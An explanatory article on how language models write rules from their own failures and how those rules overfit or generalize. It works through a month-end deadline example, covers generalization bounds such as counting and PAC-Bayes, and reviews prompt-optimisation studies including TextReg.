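# Generalization and overfitting of rules that language models write from their own failures

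## How a mistake becomes a written rule

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training, and a model whose weights stay fixed tends to repeat its mistakes. Developers can train the model further, or they can change what it reads before it answers, which takes less computation. One way to do this is to give it a rule, an instruction in ordinary language meant to govern future cases, such as "Quote prices without tax unless the customer asks" placed at the top of every conversation. Research papers also call these rules principles, lessons, insights, guidelines or memory entries.

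People can write these rules by hand, but a model can write them too. Someone shows the model a wrong answer it gave, asks what went wrong, and asks for a rule that would have prevented the error. The result is called an induced rule, and the mistakes it is based on are called the failure set. In an early example, *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) had models explain their errors, turn them into principles, and reread those principles before answering unseen questions. An induced rule may not work on new cases, because they always differ somewhat from those in the failure set.

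In an invented example, a user tells an assistant on 30 January 2027 that a reply is due in one month and asks for the deadline. The assistant answers 30 February, a date that does not exist. Under the usual convention, found in the European Union's *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971), a period ends on the last day of the final month if that month lacks the day in question, so the right answer is 28 February. The regulation also moves a deadline that falls on a Sunday, as 28 February 2027 does, to the next working day, but the example ignores weekends and holidays. The mistake is simple, but small models still do badly with calendars. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven of them on clock changes, time zones and week numbers, and the best, GPT-5-nano, got 73.2% of the naturally worded questions right with minimal instructions.

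### The four steps

The first step is to collect failures, which requires a way to tell wrong answers from right ones. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an answer key in *RIMRULE*. They ran an agent, a language model that can call outside software such as a search function, on every training question. When a run ended in a wrong answer or stopped at a tool error, they kept its full record along with the record of a correct run. In everyday use, a person's complaint often identifies the failure. The documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, advises users to write down an instruction when the assistant makes the same mistake a second time.

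Next, a model reads the failed attempt and explains what went wrong. In Gao and colleagues' system, the model compares the failed run with the correct one, looks for the root error in the reasoning, ignores later errors that follow from it, and classifies the root error as one of three types: a badly divided question, the wrong tool, or the wrong input to a tool. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also shows the model the instructions for the failed attempt and any written feedback from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) uses a simpler method, asking the model two questions about each wrong answer: "Why did the model answer incorrectly? What knowledge was missing?"

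A model's explanation of its own failure may be wrong. A successful run shows that a strategy worked at least once, whereas a failed run, according to *RRM* (2026), provides "only a diagnostic hypothesis that may not generalize". In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked by hand the lessons that two models had drawn from failed runs. In 25% to 53% of the updates they reviewed, depending on the model, the method and the task, the model had missed the real cause or named a false one. These models had no answer key, which made their job harder than the one Gao and colleagues set.

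The third step is to write the rule. For the deadline, a model might reasonably produce any of these:

- **Rule A:** for 30 January, answer 28 February.
- **Rule B:** one month after 29, 30 or 31 January is the last day of February.
- **Rule C:** when adding months, if the day does not exist in the target month, use that month's last day.
- **Rule D:** check dates carefully.
- **Rule E:** always use the last day of the following month.

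Each rule comes from a different diagnosis of the error. A model will write A if it treats the error as an isolated slip, B if it attributes the error to the shortness of February, and C if it identifies that the assistant kept the day number and changed only the month. It will write D if it attributes the error to carelessness, and E if it identifies only that the correct answer was the last day of a month.

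Gao and colleagues push their model towards a rule like C by telling it to explain the failure and then remove the details specific to that case. They test each draft by adding the rule to the prompt and rerunning the question that failed, and they discard the rule if the result does not improve. On the deadline question, this test would probably remove D, but the other four would pass.

The last step is to apply the rules to new inputs. A short list can be placed before every question, but a long one distracts the model, so Gao and colleagues translate both rules and questions into a small fixed vocabulary, rank the rules by how closely they match the question, and give the model only the top few.

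### Prompt, memory and constitution

Where a rule is stored determines when the model reads it. The simplest place is the prompt, the text that accompanies every request. Agrawal and colleagues repeatedly rewrite the prompt in response to failures and leave the model's weights unchanged.

A memory is a store that grows from one task to the next. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use three roles: one attempts the tasks, another draws lessons from the attempts, and the last files the lessons as separate entries, each with a count of how often it helped or harmed. They use the same method to prepare a fixed prompt in advance and to update a memory during use. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls such stores experiential memory and classifies them by how abstract their lessons are. Claude Code keeps both instructions that people write and notes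 that the assistant writes from their corrections, and loads both at the start of each conversation. According to its documentation, the model treats this text as context and nothing forces it to comply, so a user who needs to block an action outright has to use a separate mechanism. The same limit applies to prompts and memories generally, so a correct rule can still fail because the model does not follow it.

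A constitution is a list of rules meant to govern an AI system's behaviour or judgements as a whole. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the best-known use, in which the model answers provocative questions, criticises its answers by the listed principles and rewrites them. Training on the rewritten answers then builds the rules into the model's weights. People supplied the list in the original method, whereas *IterAlign* (2024) derives principles from failures that testers provoke. A constitution can also work without training. In *Reflect* (2026), the model corrects its draft against the principles as it answers. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) trains each lesson written from a failure directly into a small add-on to the model, which the system loads when a similar task comes up.

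### Five rules on five dates

Suppose that, without a rule, the assistant adds a month by keeping the day number and changing the month, and that it counts days correctly. The table shows the result of applying each of the five rules to five requests. "Right" means that following the rule gives the correct date, and "wrong" means that it gives an incorrect one. "Silent" means that the rule doesn't specify a date for that request, so the assistant's own answer stands.

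| | 30 Jan 2027 + 1 month | 30 Jan 2028 + 1 month | 31 Aug 2027 + 1 month | 15 Jan 2027 + 1 month | 31 Jan 2027 + 30 days | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct date | 28 Feb | 29 Feb | 30 Sep | 15 Feb | 2 Mar | |
| Assistant without a rule | 30 Feb | 30 Feb | 31 Sep | 15 Feb | 2 Mar | 2 of 5 |
| Rule A | right | wrong | silent | silent | silent | 3 of 5 |
| Rule B | right | right | silent | silent | silent | 4 of 5 |
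| Rule C | right | right | right | silent | silent | 5 of 5 |
| Rule D | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent | 2 of 5 |
| Rule E | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 3 of 5 |

Every rule except D fixes the original failure, but only C leaves the assistant with five correct answers. Rule C does not apply to the last two requests, which the assistant answers correctly without help. Rule B does not apply to the 31 August request, and without help the assistant gives the user the date 31 September.

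Rules A and E each get three answers right. Rule A fixes only the one date, and in a leap year it replaces one wrong answer with another. Rule E fixes all three month-end errors but spoils two answers that were already right, because it lacks a condition for when to adjust the date. Under the English judgment *Dodds v Walker*, the corresponding date for a legal notice needs adjusting only if the notice is given on the 31st and expires in a shorter month, or is given on the 30th (or the 29th, outside leap years) and expires in February. The ordinary answer is correct for every other date, but Rule E overrides it.

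D might make some models more attentive, but nobody can tell from its wording what a correct answer would look like. The Claude Code documentation advises against such instructions and recommends ones "concrete enough to verify", such as asking for two-space indentation instead of asking for properly formatted code.

### Training, validation, held-out and shifted data

In practice, nobody has such a table when writing the rule, so researchers approximate it by dividing their cases into groups before they start. Suppose the assistant's log holds one request from each day of January 2027, each asking for the date one month later. The log is a sample of the source distribution, the population of cases from which the failure came.

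Training data are the cases that the rule-writing model may look at, which here means the single failure of 30 January. Validation data are used to choose among the candidate rules the model has written. The model must never see the validation data, because it could then write rules to fit them. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026), the model that revises the prompt sees neither the validation questions nor their answers.

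A small validation set can easily miss the cases that matter. Of the other thirty January dates, only the 29th and the 31st cause the assistant any trouble. Five dates drawn at random from the thirty will include neither of them about 69% of the time, and then A, B, C and D all get full marks. Choosing by past failures alone can miss the damage a rule does to other cases. When Gao and colleagues prune their rules, they weigh the length of the rules against the number of recorded failures the rules correct. C and E do equally well on the three dates in the table that the assistant gets wrong, so this method would favor E because it is shorter. It would not count the errors E causes on dates outside the failure set.

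Even a good validation set can't provide the final score, because the winner among many candidates usually leads partly by luck on those particular questions. Researchers therefore keep a held-out test set of cases from the same source, which they don't use to write the rules or choose among them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) keeps its 256 training items, validation sets and held-out set separate. It scores the winning prompt, five close rivals and five prompts drawn at random on the held-out set.

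If the held-out test used all thirty remaining January dates, the assistant would get 28 right without a rule. It would also get 28 with rule A, which fixes the original failure but changes nothing else. It would get 3 with rule E and all 30 with either B or C. No number of further requests from January 2027 could distinguish B from C.

Telling them apart requires a shifted test, made of cases that differ systematically from the source, such as another month, a leap year, or a period in days. In their tool-use experiments, Gao and colleagues tested models both on held-out questions and on questions about tools absent from the training data. On one question collection, rules from its own failures raised the score of Llama 3.2, a small open model, from 26.5% to 31.1% on the held-out questions and from 35.1% to 43.1% on the unfamiliar tools. The unfamiliar-tool test had only 51 questions, so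 the model gained about four correct answers. On the other collection, the gain was smaller on the unfamiliar tools (3.5 points) than on the held-out questions (6.5 points).

Shifted cases can also be much harder. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* trained five open models on 60,011 machine-generated calendar questions. Four gave usable results on new questions from the same generator, scoring between 74.6% and 86.6%. On naturally worded questions, the models with usable results on both tests scored only 36.6% to 45.2%. The experiment changed the models' weights and involved no written rules, but its two tests differ in the same way.

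### What the failure leaves open

All these tests draw on cases other than the one that went wrong. The answer "30 February" alone does not settle what the right date was, because some software lets an impossible date run over into the next month. According to the manual for the date tools of GNU, a free operating system project, 31 December 2022 minus one month may come out as 1 December because November has no 31st. In */bin/date --date='next month' is wrong*, a user named Bianchi complained on 30 January 2011 that one such program gave March as the month after January. By that convention, the deadline in the example would be 2 March, and a model without an answer key could defend a sixth rule that gives this date.

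Real agents face the same uncertainty, because a failure shows that an answer was wrong but not which rule to write. Zhao and colleagues studied agents that learned only from failed runs, without an answer key. The agents often solved a failed task on the second try, but on unseen tasks they rarely improved for long, and some got worse. In one case "go back before a new search" turned into "always go back from a results page", which is Rule E in another setting. False lessons explain only part of this. When the researchers kept only the lessons they had verified as correct, scores on unseen tasks were still no better than with no lessons in four of five configurations. The remaining lessons were true but tied to the steps and conditions of the tasks they came from, much as A is tied to 30 January.

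## What it means for a written rule to overfit

Rule A and many of the lessons that Zhao and colleagues checked work on the case that prompted them and on few others. Statisticians call this overfitting and measure it as the difference between two averages.

The model's weights stay fixed, so only the rule text t varies. The empirical risk, Emp(t), is the share of N observed cases that the model answers wrongly with t in its prompt. The population risk, Pop(t), is the probability that the model with t answers a new case from the source distribution wrongly. The generalization gap is Pop(t) − Emp(t). Transfer is a separate measure that compares the model's error on new cases with and without the rule.

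The deadline example shows why both numbers matter. Its source distribution is uniform over the 31 dates of January 2027, and its failure set contains only 30 January.

| | Error on the failure set | Error on all 31 dates | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100% | 9.7% | −90.3 |
| Rule A (30 January only) | 0% | 6.5% | +6.5 |
| Rule B (end of January) | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule C (any missing day) | 0% | 0% | 0 |
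| Rule D ("check dates carefully") | 100% | 9.7% | −90.3 |
| Rule E (always the last day) | 0% | 87.1% | +87.1 |

Rule D has a gap of −90.3 points although it does nothing. The failure set contains only mistakes, so the assistant without a rule gets all of it wrong, while it does much better elsewhere. Rule A, the narrowest possible rule, has a gap of only 6.5 points because the assistant rarely gets January dates wrong and the rule doesn't affect 30 of the 31 dates.

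### Where the performance goes

A tester can find the flaw in Rule A only by trying new cases of the same kind as the failure, such as 29 and 31 January, which the rule leaves uncorrected. Rule A covers only one date, so a list of such rules would need a separate entry for every date that Rule C covers in one sentence.

Choosing among rules causes a different loss, because the winner usually scores best partly by luck. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) bounds this loss for prompts. If the candidates do not depend on the validation cases, the winner's validation error understates its true error by at most √(ln M / (2k)) on average, where M is the number of candidates and k the number of cases. For 20 candidates and 200 cases, that is 8.7 percentage points. The gap can be much smaller in practice because candidates tend to make the same mistakes, but Li and Long also construct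 examples in which it grows at this rate. A held-out test avoids this loss, unless somebody also uses it to decide when to stop revising the rules.

The problem gets worse when the model that writes the rules receives validation results. *VERSE* (2026), on a system for rewriting the instructions and software around an agent, gives limits on how much each kind of feedback can reveal. With 200 pass-or-fail validation tasks, a signal that the score did or did not improve reveals at most 0.7 nats per round (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the score itself at most 5.3. A list of the tasks whose outcome changed can reveal up to 220, and the full records of those tasks could reveal far more. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) makes the same point about failed cases that one round of improvement passes to the next, and requires stronger validation results before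 accepting a change.

The remaining loss occurs when the questions change from the source distribution to a shifted one, as when a model applies Rule B to the request of 31 August.

### Wrong rules and ignored rules

A rule can have a high error rate without overfitting. Suppose a rule lets 30 February run over into 2 March, but the deadline is really the last day of February. The rule is wrong on the original case and equally wrong on the 29th and the 31st. It is useless, but it doesn't overfit, because it does no worse on the new cases than on the old one.

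*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example using CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. With one set of handwritten descriptions, CLIP misclassified 92.6% of the training images and 92.8% of the test images in the OfficeHome collection.

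A good rule can also fail because the model does not follow it. This risk depends on both the model and the rule's text, so a score alone cannot show which caused the failure. A person can test the text by applying the rule by hand. If the person gets the right dates from Rule C and the assistant does not, the text is sound. An ignored rule also tends to fail on the case that prompted it, while an overfitted rule does well there.

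Sometimes an instruction changes what a model writes without improving its score. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put "Please provide a strict proof step by step" before 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each of four models solved the same number of problems on the first try with the sentence as without it (12, 19, 30 and 59). With the sentence, their first mistakes mostly came later in the answer.

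### A bound from counting texts

How many cases does it take before a low error on them guarantees a low error in general? For a rule that somebody wrote before seeing the cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer. It is a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1:

probability that |Pop(t) − Emp(t)| exceeds ε ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

With 200 independent cases, it puts the gap below about 10 points with 95% confidence.

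An induced rule needs more caution, because the model wrote it after seeing the cases and may have found a text that fits them by accident. The remedy is to make the guarantee hold for every text the model could have written. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L texts of length L. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so:

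probability that any of these texts has a gap above ε ≤ 2 V^L exp(−2Nε²)

Now set the right-hand side equal to d, the chance of error that the developer will accept, and take logarithms:

2Nε² = L ln V + ln(2/d)

ε = √((L ln V + ln(2/d)) / 2N)

So with probability at least 1 − d, every text of L tokens has a gap of at most ε, including whichever one the model writes. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses almost the same formula, with L + 1 in place of L to allow for shorter texts.

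For a rule of L = 50 tokens, a vocabulary of V = 50,000, 200 cases and d = 0.05, L ln V is about 541 and ln(2/d) is about 3.7. Dividing their sum by 400, twice the number of cases, gives 1.36, and its square root, 1.17, is the bound on the gap between the two error rates. Two error rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative, but that isn't evidence that the rule will overfit. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points would take about 27,000 cases.

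The problem is that the calculation covers about 10^235 texts, nearly all of them gibberish. Taking the logarithm considerably reduces the effect of this number. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that making a class of candidates a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the term that measures its size. Even so, 50 free choices from 50,000 tokens are too many for 200 cases.

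### Giving likely texts a better guarantee

Gibberish need not get the same allowance as a sensible sentence. Before looking at the cases, assign each text a probability p(t), with all the probabilities adding up to no more than 1. Then let the guarantee for text t fail with probability d × p(t), in place of an equal share of d for every text. The chances of failure still add up to no more than d, and the same algebra gives:

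gap ≤ √((ln(1/p(t)) + ln(2/d)) / 2N)

The term ln(1/p(t)) is the text's code length in nats, roughly the space an ideal compressor based on p would need to store it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) starts from a general theorem of this type proved by Blum and Langford.

A language model can supply p(t) by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive token. Suppose it assigns the 50-token rule a code length of 100 nats, or 2 nats per token, which means a typical next token has a probability of about one in seven. The bound then falls to 0.51 with 200 cases and 0.16 with 2,000. The guarantee is still weak with 200 cases, because a rule that makes errors on 10% of the sample could still make errors on 61% of cases in general.

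The probabilities must not depend on the cases, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) defends its choice of probabilities on this ground. This condition is easy to break with induced rules. If a developer shows a model the failures and asks for a rule, the probability the model gives that rule in the same prompt cannot be used, because the failures have made the rule more likely. The model's probability without the failures in the prompt would be valid, provided the model was not trained on them. Bertran and colleagues regard how to choose suitable probabilities for texts that agents write as an open question.

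### Bounds on real prompts

Akinwande and colleagues were early to apply this idea to prompts. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, whose guarantee weakens as the chosen solution becomes less probable under the initial assumptions, and took the probabilities from the language model LLaMA-7B. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, CLIP had a test error of 25.6% with class descriptions written by people. The upper bound on this error was 44.8% when calculated by counting texts and 31.9% when calculated from LLaMA-7B's probabilities.

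They also had a program build descriptions word by word, keeping whichever words most reduced the training error. When they gave it randomly wrong labels, training and test accuracy fell together, so the search could not find descriptions that fitted the noise. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, with only 20 images per class, the language-model bound on test error was 63.4%, while the true test error was 13.8%. All these figures depend on the assumption that CLIP had not trained on the images used to choose the descriptions, which nobody outside its developer could verify.

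Rules written from failures usually rest on small samples, and Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to get useful bounds for such samples. Their theorem allows m of the n examples to be used to write a preliminary prompt, and a language model given that prompt then supplies p(t). The bound improves if the final text becomes more likely, but the formula now divides by n − m instead of n.

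In one experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether online comments were hate speech, using roughly 150 to 300 labelled examples. A program revised the prompt for 200 steps, aiming either for accuracy alone or for the lowest bound. The search for accuracy produced a long question listing race, religion and other characteristics, with a code length of 83 nats. It misclassified 8.7% of the training comments and 14.1% of the test comments. When the program minimised the bound, and the language model had first read a short handwritten description of the task, the result was "Is this hate speech?", with a code length of 17 nats. This prompt misclassified 13.1% of the training comments and 11.2% of the test comments.

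The longer prompt did better in training and worse on the test, which is what overfitting would look like. The evidence is thin, because the 95% confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap. The shorter prompt's bound was 0.468, the lowest that Madras and colleagues obtained, but they concede it is too loose to be much use when the real error was 11.2%. A preliminary prompt that the program had optimised using prompts from an earlier run led to a slightly lower test error (10.4%) but a looser bound (0.695).

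Bertran and colleagues found stronger evidence that short descriptions resist overfitting, though they studied agents that develop machine-learning models rather than written rules. One agent searched for a good training method using validation scores. Another then had to reproduce the result from a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, without the validation data, and largely succeeded. The researchers also gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. These gaps disappeared when the method had to be described in a short prompt.

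### Prompt length against sample size

Yu and colleagues ask how many examples a prompt of a given length needs. Their upper bound on the gap is (√(8L ln(V + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/d))) / √N. For the 50-token rule and 200 cases, the bound is 4.7, about four times the figure from simple counting. It is useful because it implies that the required number of examples grows in proportion to the length of the prompt.

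Yu and colleagues claim that this relation is tight, and they support the claim with a construction. Suppose someone draws N questions at random from a large pool. If prompts are long enough, every possible sample can have its own prompt. Yu and colleagues prove that some transformer, the type of network behind current language models, could then answer correctly on every question in the sample that its prompt identifies and wrongly on all the others. By their formula, about 93 tokens suffice for a sample of 200 questions, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a gap of at least 95 points.

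Any guarantee that covers every transformer and every distribution therefore needs a sample size roughly proportional to prompt length. This is a worst case, because the proof uses a transformer built to memorise samples, and an ordinary model reading a 93-token rule about dates is not built that way. Yu and colleagues also call their theorem, to their knowledge, the first result on generalization for prompting, but Akinwande and colleagues had published bounds on prompts three years earlier.

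### What the bounds leave out

All of these guarantees assume independent cases from the distribution where the rule will be used. Collected failures don't meet this assumption, because somebody chose them for being wrong. At best, they are an independent sample of the assistant's failures. A bound could then limit the share of further failures that a rule leaves uncorrected, but it would not cover the 28 answers that were already right, and Rule E spoils 27 of them.

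When a model's answers vary randomly, a rule can also appear to work by chance. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, one wrong answer can still put the question in the failure set. A rule that does nothing will then appear to fix the failure on 70% of second attempts.

The failures often aren't independent either. An agent that misreads one web page may fail at the next ten steps for the same reason. Li and Long show that many passages from one document count statistically as one heavily weighted block. By the same reasoning, 200 failed steps spread evenly over ten runs count as about ten independent cases. With N = 10, even a rule that somebody wrote before seeing any of the failures has a bound of 0.43.

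More data would help with dependence, and a random sample of all requests would reveal the damage from Rule E, but neither would help with a shifted distribution. In January, Rules B and C both have zero empirical risk and zero population risk, so neither has a gap. They first differ at the end of March, when one month after 31 March is 30 April and Rule B no longer applies.

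## Rules tied to the example that failed

Rule B names January, but the assistant also gives impossible dates when it adds a month to 31 March, 31 May, 31 August or 31 October. January was an incidental detail of the failed request, and the model that wrote the rule copied it into the condition.

A rule like this is a case patch, meaning that it corrects little beyond one failed example and near copies of it. To recognise one, a person can change only the details of the failed request that did not cause the mistake and see whether the rule still applies. For example, the deadline request could move from 30 January to 31 August because, like 30 February, 31 September does not exist. Moving it to 30 August would remove the cause of the mistake, since 30 September exists and the assistant gets that date right without the rule.

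### Four forms of case patch

| Form | Example | Step where it arises | Changed request to which it does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | For 30 January, answer 28 February | Writing the rule | 31 January + 1 month |
| Name or number from the example | One month after 29, 30 or 31 January is the last day of February | Writing the rule | 31 August + 1 month |
| Surface cue mistaken for the cause | If a reply is due in a month, answer with the last day of next month | Explaining the failure | A payment due one month after 30 January |
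| Growing list of exceptions | Separate entries for 30 January, 31 March and 31 May | Repeated rounds of revision | 31 August + 1 month |

A stored answer occurs when the model writes down the correct result instead of a way to reach it. A program can catch the crudest versions by looking for copied text, but this check misses paraphrases. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) covers 19 runs of a prompt optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise its score. The optimiser's instructions forbade reusing the scenario of any question it had seen, and 16 of the 19 final prompts contained no eight-word sequence copied from the benchmark.

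In the 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation questions and 5.2 points on the held-out test. The optimiser had also used the validation questions as feedback. The gain was about a third smaller on the test, although most of the prompts contained no copied text. Some of that difference could come from paraphrased answers in the prompts, or from luck in selecting the winning prompt.

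A rule can also contain a general procedure and still name something from the failed case. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives two rules for an object-counting task. The first is to list every item before giving the total, and the second is to count tomatoes as vegetables whenever they appear. If a tester replaces the tomatoes with cucumbers, which invite the same confusion, the second rule no longer applies. The model should have removed such details when it wrote the rule, as Gao and colleagues instruct their model to do.

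Removing details doesn't help if the model has misread the cause. In the deadline example, it might conclude that the answer was the end of the month because the request concerned a reply. Two other requests expose this mistake. The rule doesn't apply to a payment due one month after 30 January, so the assistant answers 30 February. It does apply to a reply due one month after 15 January, and wrongly gives 28 February.

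A list of exceptions is harder to recognise because each entry may be correct. When the assistant adds one month in a non-leap year, only seven starting dates need adjusting. Seven entries would cover them, but requests to add two months would need a new list. In a much larger example from *SAGE* (2026), the optimiser had instructions to trace every addition to specific errors, write concrete "if X then Y" rules, and keep all the rules already in the prompt. On FiNER, a test of labelling figures in financial reports, the prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens as the optimiser added rules for telling similar labels apart, and this prompt did poorly on test questions. Prompts from two other optimisers levelled off at around 3,000 tokens.

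The same method doesn't always produce long lists. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone apps, it produced the shortest prompts. They ended at about 1,500 tokens, half the length of a rival's, because the optimiser had diagnosed a specific fault to fix. A task with many similar labels may need a long list of distinctions, so the evidence against the FiNER prompt is its poor performance on new questions, not its length.

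Changing the details also requires knowing which ones are incidental, and a single failure often doesn't show this. For example, if a company has agreed to give one customer 45 days to reply, that customer's name belongs in the rule.

### Length and scope in TextReg

Fu and colleagues try to keep case patches out while a program is still revising the prompt. They call the problem prompt distributional overfitting and define it with a version of the generalization gap:

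gap = error on a shifted distribution − error on the training cases

A prompt overfits in this sense if revising it lowers the training error but widens the gap between that error and the error on harder questions. This can happen even when the revision lowers both errors. If training error falls from 20% to 10% and error on harder questions falls from 40% to 35%, the gap grows from 20 points to 25. Whether a revision does harm depends on transfer, which Fu and colleagues' main results also show.

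They attribute the problem to prompts that become longer while their rules become narrower. The scope of a rule r, written s(r), is its average relevance over all the inputs that someone might reasonably give the model for the same task, including ones with different wording, size or difficulty. It runs from 0 to 1. The inefficiency of a prompt p is then:

I(p) = length of p in tokens × (1 − mean scope of its rules)

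A 400-token prompt whose rules have a mean scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 400 × (1 − 0.9) = 40. A 1,600-token prompt with a mean scope of 0.3 has an inefficiency of 1,600 × (1 − 0.3) = 1,120. The second prompt's inefficiency is 28 times as high because the prompt is four times as long and its narrowness factor is seven times as large.

The definition leaves room for disagreement about what counts as relevant. Rule C changes the answer for seven of the 365 starting dates in an ordinary year, so its scope would be about 0.02 if only those dates count. But checking whether the day exists makes sense whenever the assistant adds months, and counting all those cases would give the rule a scope near 1.

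Because scope is averaged over rules, padding can also lower a prompt's inefficiency. Suppose the 1,600-token prompt has ten rules, and someone adds ten sentences like "Read the question carefully", each ten tokens long and relevant to every question. The mean scope rises from 0.3 to 0.65, so the inefficiency falls from 1,120 to 595, even though the prompt is now 1,700 tokens long and none of the original rules has improved.

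The formula also doesn't account for whether a rule is correct. Rule E applies to every request that adds a month, so it has the highest possible scope for that task. Fu and colleagues address this by defining the ideal prompt as the one that minimises training error plus λ times I(p), where λ sets how much inefficiency matters. This sum would count against Rule E if the training cases included ordinary dates such as 15 January. However, they present it as a description of their aim, and their program never calculates it. The program counts tokens exactly, but it only uses a language model to judge whether the rules seem to have become narrower.

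### How TextReg filters feedback

In TextReg, Fu and colleagues build on TextGrad, a method in which one model criticises another's answers and rewrites the prompt in response. They add checks before, during and after the rewriting.

Before rewriting, a model reads each criticism together with the question and answer that prompted it. It labels the criticism as a general rule, a fix for that one case or a comment on style, and passes on only the general rules, after removing any names and numbers. In the deadline example, it would ideally keep "check that the day exists in the target month" and discard "answer 28 February" and "write the date in full".

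The model also sees a list of the rules it has accepted, with a count of how often each has come up. A rule that recurs is more likely to be general, so a rule with a high count is easier to accept. By the end of a run, the list held 27.4 rules on average, and 79% of accepted rule mentions matched a rule already on the list.

This filter could reject a good rule with a rare trigger, because the instructions tell the model to discard a fix for a rare scenario if nothing similar is on the list. Missing days affect only seven starting dates a year, so Rule C might look like such a fix the first time a model proposes it.

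After each rewrite, TextReg compares the new prompt with the previous one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, TextReg requests a shorter version. A model also labels each changed rule a case patch unless there is clear evidence that the rule is general. If the prompt seems to have become more specific, TextReg requests broader wording or the removal of the patches.

The next rewrite combines these requests with the new corrections. If they conflict, the model tries to express the correction in the shorter or broader form. If it can't, the correction takes priority, so a long or specialised rule can stay if the task needs it.

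Throughout, a model judges how broadly each rule applies, and the scope itself is not measured. A tester could estimate s(r) by counting how many of a few hundred varied questions each rule is relevant to. Without such a count, a better score does not show that the rules became broader.

### Results on harder questions

Fu and colleagues had the program write prompts for three source tasks: putting three objects in order from clues, tracking three objects through a series of swaps, and GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Each run had 12 rounds of three training questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered the questions, and GPT-4o wrote the criticism and revised the prompts.

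They then tested the prompts on versions of the first two tasks with five and seven objects, and on two other sets of arithmetic problems, SVAMP and MultiArith. They ran these tests on four small models and averaged each revised prompt's score over four runs with different random seeds. Besides TextGrad, the comparison included REVOLVE, a related method that also tracks how answers change between rounds, and a plain instruction to think step by step.

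The results for Phi-3.5-Mini show how badly revision can go:

| Accuracy with Phi-3.5-Mini (%) | Plain prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 57.0 | 46.1 | 43.4 | 57.9 |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 50.5 | 46.4 | 38.7 | 55.2 |
| Swaps, 5 objects | 89.6 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 94.1 |
| Swaps, 7 objects | 89.1 | 92.8 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| SVAMP | 90.4 | 80.6 | 87.0 | 88.5 |
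| MultiArith | 97.0 | 86.8 | 95.1 | 94.7 |

REVOLVE scored below the plain prompt on all six tests. TextReg scored above it on four and below it on both arithmetic collections. Fu and colleagues report that TextReg gains up to 11.8 points over TextGrad and 16.5 over REVOLVE. Both figures come from the two ordering tests in this table, where TextGrad and REVOLVE scored below the plain prompt. TextReg's gains over the plain prompt on those tests were 0.9 and 4.7 points.

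Phi-3.5-Mini was the worst case. Across the four models and six tests, TextGrad scored below the plain prompt in 14 of 24 combinations and above it in seven. With Llama-3.1-8B and seven swapped objects, TextGrad raised accuracy from 48.5% to 66.7%, so prompts written with no check on narrowness can evidently transfer well. TextReg raised accuracy to 76.6% on the same test.

A held-out test on the source tasks would have wrongly favoured TextGrad. On new three-object questions, TextGrad scored 92.2% for ordering and 89.8% for swaps, while TextReg scored 91.5% and 86.0%. TextReg did better only on questions with more objects, much as Rule C does better than Rule B only outside January.

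### Whether narrow rules caused the losses

Prompt length alone does not explain the results. In two of the models, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens while average accuracy on the seven-object tests fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. But REVOLVE's final prompts were shorter than TextReg's (131 versus 160 tokens) and still had lower accuracy (43.9% versus 47.0%). When Fu and colleagues added a length penalty to TextGrad, it still scored lower than TextReg on all four tests with more objects.

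Extra computation explains more of TextReg's lead. TextReg made 174 calls to GPT-4o per run, while TextGrad made 84. When Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad 180 calls, so that it could choose the best of eight rewrites in each round, TextReg's average lead over it on those four tests shrank from 7.0 points to 2.3. Giving REVOLVE extra calls did not consistently help.

The tests changed the model along with the task, giving other models prompts based on Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that whether a prompt written for one model helps another depends on the pair of models.

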